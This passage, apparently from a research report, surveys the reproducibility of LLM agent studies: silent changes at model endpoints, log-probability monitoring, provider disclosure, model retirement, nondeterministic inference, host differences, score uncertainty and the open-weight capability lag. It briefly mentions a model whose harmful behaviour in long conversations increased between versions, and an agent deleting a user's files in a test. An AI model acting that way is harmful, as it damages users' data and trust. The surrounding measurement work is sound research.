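The same paper describes a more recent test in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour reversed between the two runs. OpenAI can point that name at newer versions, so an application that used it could have changed in the same way without any edit to its code.

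### Tracking log-probabilities

Running benchmarks repeatedly to detect changes in a model is expensive. One project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cheaper signal, the log-probabilities that some endpoints return with each token. These are the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model calculated, so 0 means certainty and −0.7 means a probability of about 50%.

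The monitoring works as follows:

1. Every hour, send the endpoint the single letter "x" and request one token of output, together with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens (5 to 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. Take two adjacent windows of 24 responses, so that each covers a day, and average each token's log-probability within each window. If a response omits a token, use the lowest value in that response.
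3. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
4. Compare S with its own recent history at that endpoint, over 100 values. Flag a change if S is above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean.

The averaging is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. The history matters because some endpoints fluctuate much more than others.

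Suppose an endpoint returns three tokens with average log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.8 on one day and −1.4, −0.6 and −4.1 on the next. The absolute differences are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, so their mean, S, is 1.07. If S at this endpoint normally averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the second threshold is 0.05 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.29, and the monitor flags a change. These thresholds are strict, since an S of 1.0 means that the probabilities have typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7.

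To test the signal, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. They scored each detection method by its AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, and repeated testing on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking is more accurate overall. But at GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks costs $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

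### What the monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and the other three were at xAI and Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Adjusted for how long each endpoint was observed, the rate was about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year across OpenAI, xAI and Azure, and about 1.1 across the seven companies serving open-weight models. Published weights evidently do not guarantee a stable endpoint, since the host decides how to run them.

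These changes are only suspected, because Chauvin and colleagues had no record of what the providers had done. When they asked about some earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from a new driver, and at least one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer.

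Coverage was also uneven, because only 23% of the working endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and the ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google. No changes were detected at OpenAI, which somewhat supports its promise not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs (quoted in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025). But the test would miss a filter that acts only on requests about exploits, since that filter would not alter the response to "x".

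A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detects model changes without log-probabilities. Its method finds prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights alters which is more likely. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change.

One of the eight matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. A harness that still requested the old model would have received answers from the new one, and only a builder who read the changelog would have known. Sometimes the provider does not know either. The same paper describes bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16%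 of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall studied documentation rather than model behaviour, scoring nine model developers on 29 questions about versions, release notes, retirement and safety evaluations, and seven hosts on four further questions. One person scored them using public documents and ordinary access to the endpoints, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

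| Practice | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that pin one version | 5 |
| Lists which version each general name now points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated for safety | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

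Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Even OpenAI's long safety report on GPT-5 uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can call a version named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not connect those names to that version, so an auditor cannot tell which version produced the published numbers. Only Anthropic names the version it evaluated, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest results among several internal versions.

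Hosts of open-weight models also leave gaps in what they disclose. Of the seven, only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies every deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could offer a verifiable link if they chose to. It is good evidence for hosts of open-weight models, but a closed provider would need a way to let outsiders check a hash of files they cannot see.

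Contracts can also hinder outside checks. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products. The scorecard does not count unannounced changes, and a developer with poor documentation may still run a very stable service.

### What retirement does to published research

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) studied how long the models used in medical papers remain available. They used GPT-4o to extract model names from abstracts published between 2022 and early 2026, then looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common models. The resulting dataset had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. Closed commercial models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, whose versions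 outsiders cannot track.

For about 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to do so within two years. Among closed commercial models alone, the figure was 54%. Only 2.9% of all mentions concerned a model that had already been retired at publication. The percentages count mentions, so a paper that compares five models counts five times.

The study probably understates the problem in one respect, because it excludes papers that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are the hardest to repeat. However, a medical finding can remain valid after the original model is retired if it also holds for other models. Readers still lose the chance to rerun the original test, for example to check a surprising result. A third of the study's papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

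Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat results from papers at two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of the 85 papers they started with, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 were usable. The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results.

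Of the five papers, two were partly reproducible and three were not reproducible. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages, but the new runs gave 46% to 55%. In another paper, a prompting method had improved summaries of Python and PHP code, but in the new runs it did worse than the baseline, which changed the paper's conclusion.

These failures are weak evidence of silent changes. The translation paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one and may have tested a different version from the original study. Most of the 18 attempts ran into problems such as missing scripts and unspecified software libraries, which would also have stopped an attempt to repeat a study of an open-weight model. Retired models affected five of the 18 and were the only obstacle specific to commercial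 models.

### The scientific case against closed models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should use open-weight models whenever they can. One reason they give is the instability already described, which they call the versioning problem. They also raise two objections to closed models that would remain even if a provider never changed anything.

Hidden components behind a closed endpoint cause the credit assignment problem, which is the difficulty of telling which part of a system produced a result. If the endpoint does well at arithmetic, the reason could be the model or a hidden calculator. A researcher can measure how well the whole product performs, but cannot attribute the result to the model's size or training.

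The information restriction problem is that researchers cannot answer some questions about a model from its text output alone. Michaelov and colleagues use the example of someone who forgot a pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater to make one. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it assigns to "leaves", which is odd but possible, and "water", which is not. Most closed endpoints do not return probabilities for words the researcher chooses. Asking the model which word is better tests its ability to answer questions, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

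They conclude that closed models suit work that shows something is possible, or that produces answers people can check independently, such as mathematical proofs. Closed models would be suitable for evaluating models, comparing them or explaining their behaviour from outputs only if providers solved the problems above. Research on a model's internal workings needs the weights.

One objection to studying only open-weight models is that the most capable systems are closed, so the research would miss what matters most. Michaelov and colleagues answer that claims about a closed model's superiority are unreliable, so reported performance alone is not a good reason to choose one. This is too strong, because a product that uses a hidden calculator still does well, even if its success is hard to explain. Someone deciding whether to trust it with a payment card needs to test the product itself. The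 exceptions that Michaelov and colleagues make allow for much of this, including studies of how deployed systems affect people and evidence that a system can cause harm.

Results from a closed model can support dated claims about particular products. If a closed agent deletes a user's files in a test in May, the test shows that such an agent can do this, whatever the provider changes in June. But results from a single endpoint that nobody can inspect or preserve are not enough to justify a general claim, such as that accessibility trees make agents more accurate.

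Downloading an open-weight model solves the versioning problem, but using a hosted one solves it only if the host keeps its setup fixed. Michaelov and colleagues propose hosted open-weight models for researchers without the hardware to run their own, but they overstate the case by saying that these services all resolve the problem. The 34 suspected changes on open-weight endpoints suggest that some do not.

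### What researchers and builders can do

The easiest remedy is to use a dated version of the model and report it, but many papers still don't. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers and found that 32% had missing or vague version information for models, data or software. In 2025 the figure was 41%. They want conferences to require papers that use closed models to report the version, date of access and decoding settings, and to provide archived prompts and sample logs.

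An agent's trajectories are worth keeping in full because a hosted model can be withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through one commercial host and finished in June 2026. By mid-July the host had withdrawn four of them. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still redo most of the analysis, including a check showing that another reasonable way of merging repeated measurements would have changed half the rows in the results table.

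Saved trajectories let other researchers look for mistakes in an agent's work, or grade it again after the original grading model is no longer available, but they don't show what the agent would have done with a different prompt. Anyone can still download and run Gemma 3 12B, one of the four withdrawn models, so Sarkar's statement that nobody can re-examine them is true only of the host's versions.

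Builders can also test for changes themselves. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes sending every endpoint a fixed set of ordinary prompts and watching for shifts in the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic checks that block an update until it passes the builder's tests. These checks work when the provider releases the update under a new name. If the provider changes the model silently, the new version is already handling requests by the time a test can fail, so the builder can only switch to another model or stop the agent.

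The most useful addition to a research study of a closed-model agent is a comparison run with an open-weight model on the same tasks in the same harness. If accessibility trees help both agents, the conclusion no longer depends on the closed model, and others can keep testing it after that model is retired. The comparison also helps explain why later results differ, since agents often work on live websites, which can change as well as the model. If a repeat six months later gives the closed agent a much lower score while the open-weight agent scores about the same, a change at the closed model's endpoint is a more likely cause than changes to the websites. If both scores fall, the websites are the first thing to check. Comparing results over time this way only works if the researcher kept a copy of the open-weight model and its settings.

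## What fixed weights make repeatable and what they leave to vary

Rerunning an agent exactly requires the same weights, which researchers can keep by downloading an open-weight model. But the software that runs the model, its settings, the hardware and the websites the agent visits can still change, and all of these affect what the agent does.

A model's answers can vary widely even when its weights stay the same. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, described sending the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero, so that the system always picked the likeliest token. The answers should have been identical, but there were 80 versions, and the most common appeared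 only 78 times. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Sampling and rounding

Many agents run at a temperature above zero, where the system draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so reusing the seed should reproduce the draws. But even with the same seed, a standard sampling routine can draw differently depending on which other requests the server is handling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement routine, built for the model-serving program SGLang, that always picks the same token from the same seed and probabilities.

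The probabilities still have to match, and rounding can prevent that. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, but a model adds a great many numbers for every token, and sometimes the two most likely tokens are so close in probability that rounding determines which one ranks higher.

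The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how busy it is, because it processes several requests together as a batch. In a large batch, each core of the graphics processor can do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The rounding therefore varies with the number of requests from other people, which the user can neither see nor control.

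Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same bits each time. At least for the calculations that produce text, they reject the common explanation that results vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

A researcher with a private machine can avoid most of the load effect by sending one request at a time. When Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) did this with six programs for running models in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, most of the programs gave exactly the same score in all twelve repeats of the maths, science and coding tests. But sending one request at a time leaves much of an expensive processor idle, which is a serious drawback for an agent study with thousands of runs.

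### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

The alternative is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics processor, so that they always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab calls such kernels batch-invariant. The hardest operation to convert was attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard kernels split the text into a number of pieces that depends on how many cores are free. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

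Batch-invariant inference is slower than normal inference. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers normally and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

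On a shared server, making one user's output repeatable can slow down other users' requests too. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, only one of which needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower batch-invariant kernels, and total output fell by 56%. LLM-42's method generates text at normal speed, then checks it with a calculation of fixed shape and goes back to wherever the two disagree. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch so that it can use ordinary fast kernels, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

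Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in chunks or reuse its earlier work on the start of a prompt. Reuse is especially useful for agents, since each call repeats most of the previous one. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. With the same model, set-up, prompt and random state, every logit (the raw score behind a token's probability) must match bit for bit, however the server organises the work.

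Each model and set-up went through 784 comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another widely used serving program, passed all of them. With Gemma 3 4B, it passed only 209 or 447, depending on the attention kernel. A mismatch may not change the text, because the most likely token may stay the same, but a researcher who turns this mode on may still not get exact reruns.

Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, passed every comparison on seven models, and they proved that its design meets the standard, given some assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The proof does not cover a change of hardware or numerical precision. Vosti is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang. It also runs on only one graphics processor, which excludes the largest open-weight models because they need several, although Thinking Machines Lab got its identical answers from a model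 with 235 billion parameters.

### Engines, precision and templates

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and generates text. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and compared five of them with a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same and the temperature at zero. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers.

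That was the most extreme case. Across all 20 combinations of model and test, the median gap between the best and worst program was 3.3 points. But programs with similar scores can still give different answers. In the extreme case, Ollama's answers differed from the reference on 27% of the questions, well above the 16.6-point gap in the score. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to default settings, which users can correct, and partly to rounding in the optimisations that make engines fast. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing just the attention kernel inside a single engine altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

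Results can also vary with numerical precision. Developers often release weights as 16-bit numbers, and hosts or users may shorten these to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which is called quantization. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which quantization lowered accuracy by 2 to 8 points. A quantized model may keep its name even though its weights differ from the ones the developer released.

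Masoudian and colleagues also isolated the effect of prompt handling by running the same engine and weights through a wrapper called LangChain. This moved the scores of a small Llama model by an average of 4.9 points. Under default settings, about 39% of the variation in scores came from the choice of framework, and the rest from random sampling and differing defaults. They tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for the much larger models behind most agents.

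Agents are especially vulnerable to faults in prompt handling because they depend on tool calls. A chat template, a script released with the model, turns the conversation and the list of tools into one sequence of tokens and marks whose turn it is. A parser then extracts any tool call from the model's response and passes it to the harness in a structured form. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang recognise a tool call only if the operator has specified a parser.

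vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells how an engineer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls from a test on which Moonshot's own service produced 1,286. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
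- The parser expected labels such as "functions.search:2" and discarded calls labelled "search:2".

After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to 1,007, but another 318 failed the check. Some of these were for tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to currently available tools. The service also rewrites old tool-call labels into the expected form. Neither step came with the weights, so an exact copy of the file was not enough to reproduce what Moonshot's customers received.

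Small changes to the instructions also matter. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), adding a few sentences about multi-turn conversations improved the tool use of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model about as much as further training typically does.

### One model on several hosts

A builder who uses a host leaves most of these choices to the host. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares hosts by sending each one the same 4,000 requests. The table gives some results from Moonshot's November 2025 test of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2. Timing agreement is an F1 score that reflects both missed and unnecessary tool calls, with Moonshot's own service as the standard.

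| Service | Tool calls attempted | Calls in valid form | Timing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | Standard |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Repeated tests of Moonshot's service matched each other only about 84% of the time, so a score of 80% is close to normal. Nebius's score of 51% is well below that, and agents running on it would have called tools about half as often as those on Moonshot's service. A good result on one model also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. All of DeepInfra's calls were valid here, but only 87% were valid with the related model Kimi K2 Thinking.

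Moonshot sells access to its own service, so it benefits when its competitors look unreliable. But it has published the code and half of the test requests, so others can check the results. The test measures single tool calls rather than finished tasks, and a harness that retries may recover from an invalid call. The results therefore do not measure how many bookings would fail on each host.

By 2026 Moonshot AI had traced many complaints about poor benchmark scores to users' sampling settings, and had also found widespread gaps between its own service and other hosts. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents six checks for hosts, including long maths problems meant to expose faults that short tests miss. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

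*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also differ in how much text they let a model process at once. A long agent run might fit within the limit on one host but lose its early history on another.

Even a careful study can run under a setting its author did not request. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested an agent that adjusted the targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Rosenthal tied the experiment to one host, turned off automatic switching to others, and requested that the model's step-by-step reasoning be off, but the host's chat template did not apply that request. Rosenthal found reasoning in the responses and reported the setting that had actually applied. Someone repeating the study on a host that applied the request would have tested a different agent.

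### How differences build up over a run

Small differences compound over a run even when nobody has updated the model. Suppose two runs have an independent 1% chance of taking different actions at each step. The chance that they are still identical after k steps is 0.99^k, which is about 61% for 50 steps. Computer-use tests such as OSWorld 2.0 set much longer tasks, and after 318 steps the chance is about 4%.

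The 1% is only an illustration, and real runs can diverge much sooner. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then tried different solutions.

Websites add variation that model settings cannot remove. If the cheapest train sells out between two runs, the same model should choose a different fare. A slow page may still be loading when the harness takes its screenshot. A researcher can avoid this by running private copies of the sites and resetting them before each run, but then the test no longer shows how the agent handles the live web.

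### How uncertain a score is

Even a perfectly controlled test covers a limited number of tasks. If the tasks are a random sample and their outcomes are independent, the standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If an agent completes 62 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.62 × 0.38/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 72%. With 500 tasks, the standard error would be 2.2 points. If two agents with similar scores are each tested on a separate sample of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between them is 6.9 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be due to chance.

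Repeating the same tasks removes uncertainty from the choice of tasks and leaves only the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three models and two harnesses this way on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement under these conditions takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. A 2-point gain based on one run of each agent is therefore very weak evidence of improvement.

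Average scores can also make an agent look much more consistent than it is. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on the researchers' own servers. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent based on the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 planning and optimisation problems. The agent solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. Among the 34 hardest, it solved 11 at least once but only one all three times. For computer-use agents, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an expense claim on which two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one could not reproduce it reliably. For someone who relies on an agent for real bookings, the share of tasks it completes on every run matters more than its best run.

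Fixing the seed and using batch-invariant kernels would make all three runs identical. This would help an engineer find out why the agent picked the wrong fare, but it would not show how reliable the agent is, because a lucky result would appear in all three runs. To estimate reliability, researchers need runs with different seeds.

### Ten runs of the same simulated society

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) placed 50 agents in a closed world with three social media platforms, gave them no goals and let them decide whom to contact. They ran this world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total.

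Before the first run, the researchers pinned the weights and the packaged copy of vLLM by digest, or content hash. The model, Qwen3.5-122B, ran at 16-bit precision on 32 graphics processors. They published the vLLM version, the temperature and the other sampling settings, and checked that the software passing requests to the model added no sampling settings of its own. They ruled out closed models for the repeated runs because providers identify them by name, not by digest. Closed services also generally withhold the model's full reasoning, which the researchers needed to measure the emotions it expressed.

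Alisch and colleagues fixed no random seeds, so their ten simulated worlds developed differently. Even so, 32 of 37 measures of the society were stable across the worlds, and some of the same pairs of agents formed lasting relationships in several worlds, more often than chance would explain. When they ran ten worlds with another open-weight model, Llama 4 Scout, pairs did not recur more often than chance would explain. The finding about pairs is therefore repeatable in their main set-up but may not hold for simulated societies in general.

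Even with the right weights and the right version of vLLM, outsiders cannot fully repeat the study. The platform that runs the worlds is proprietary, so they would have to rebuild the worlds themselves. The analysis scripts are available only on request.

### What to record

Many studies omit much more basic information. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine they used. A third of the code releases did not list the other software they needed.

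Rosenthal lists the weights, chat template, sampling settings, seeds, communication protocol and host as things to specify. These cover the model, but an agent study also has to describe the harness, the environment and the runs.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Digest, source and numerical precision |
| Engine | Name, version, digest, attention kernel and whether a repeatable mode was on |
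| Hardware | Type and number of processors, how they share the model, and the largest batch allowed |
| Prompts and tools | System prompt, chat template, tool descriptions and parser |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, output limit and seeds |
| Host, if used | Name, dates, context limit and whether requests could go to another host |
| Harness | Code, step limit and rules for retrying |
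| Environment | A copy of the websites and their starting data, or the dates of tests on live sites |
| Results | Every trajectory, the outcome of each task in each run, and confidence intervals |

Researchers should record both the settings they requested and the settings that actually applied, since a host may ignore a request. Where the engine allows it, they should also save the exact tokens that reached the model on each call. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 calls this the only way to be certain what the model received, and it would have revealed both the missing marker and the stray code in the prompt.

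## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A builder who wants weights that no provider can withdraw usually has to accept a less capable model. Analysts express the difference as a lag, the time between the first date a closed model reached a given score and the date of an open-weight model that matched it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from analysts using different tests and counting from different dates.

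### Lag at release and lag today

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first publicly available closed model to score as high was Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 64 days earlier, so the lag at release was 64 days. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Nobody had by 3 December, when the lag reached 93 days.

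Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and had only reached the level of Claude Fable 5, released 175 days earlier in June. Raschka's earlier cases show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

The lag also depends on which date the analyst uses for the open-weight model. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. That gives a lag of 52 days for anyone content to use Moonshot's own endpoint, while those who needed the weights had to wait another 12 days.

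Raschka took the scores from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index puts models released years apart on one scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

Measuring the lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score tends to favour open-weight models, because the best closed score rises in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 300 on 1 January and the next one scores 340 on 1 June. An open-weight model that scores 305 on 1 July is barely better than the January model, but its lag is counted as 30 days instead of something closer to 181, because the June model was the first closed one to reach 305.

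Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same method to another Artificial Analysis index in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already out and scored 60.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining benchmarks into one score takes more than averaging them. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that a benchmark can't distinguish between two models that both score 0% or both score 100%. Models improve so fast that each benchmark is informative for only a short time, and few models have been run on all the same benchmarks.

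*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes Epoch's statistical model, which estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. If models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's results link the two benchmarks, so A and C can be compared. The resulting score is called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

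In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

To get the four-month lag, Epoch took each day from 1 January to 28 May, found the open-weight model with the highest score so far, and looked for the last date when the best closed model was no better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This rule is lenient, since a model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The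 choice of rule therefore changes the lag by two months, twice the change since 2025, so the change since 2025 is weak evidence that the gap is widening.

Even a six-month lag may understate the gap. Epoch compares the 8-point difference to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The dates in Epoch's data suggest why the two measures disagree. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November). On those three scores, the stricter rule counts from November, when Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level, and gives a lag of five months. But GPT-5, the closed model that K2.6 had overtaken, was by then more than eight months old. A four-month lag therefore does not mean that an open-weight model performs like a closed model from four months earlier.

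Epoch has not updated its overall figure since May. It also lists two narrower estimates of the gap, about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months for cyber capability (October). Mozilla put the gap between the best closed and open-weight models at 5 ECI points on 1 September, soon after Kimi K3 came out. Because Mozilla's figure is for a single day and Epoch's 8 points are a five-month average, the difference between them does not show that the gap had narrowed permanently.

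### Longer lags on private tests

A 2026 analysis compared open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks, whose questions developers can see, and eight private ones, whose questions are partly or entirely hidden. It found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

The analysis used thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the lag at each one as the time between a closed model first passing it and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months, which matches Raschka's 130 days for the same model. The gap was smallest around then and has grown since, on both kinds of test.

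The best official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after its release in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had reported, V4 Pro seemed to match Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

CAISI borrows its method from school exams, where it separates how good the students are from how hard the questions are. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

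p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales capability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 has odds of 10^(199/400), or about 3 to 1, which is a 76% chance. GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or 93%.

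The difference varied greatly from test to test:

| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, though some outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 63% | 79% |
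| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

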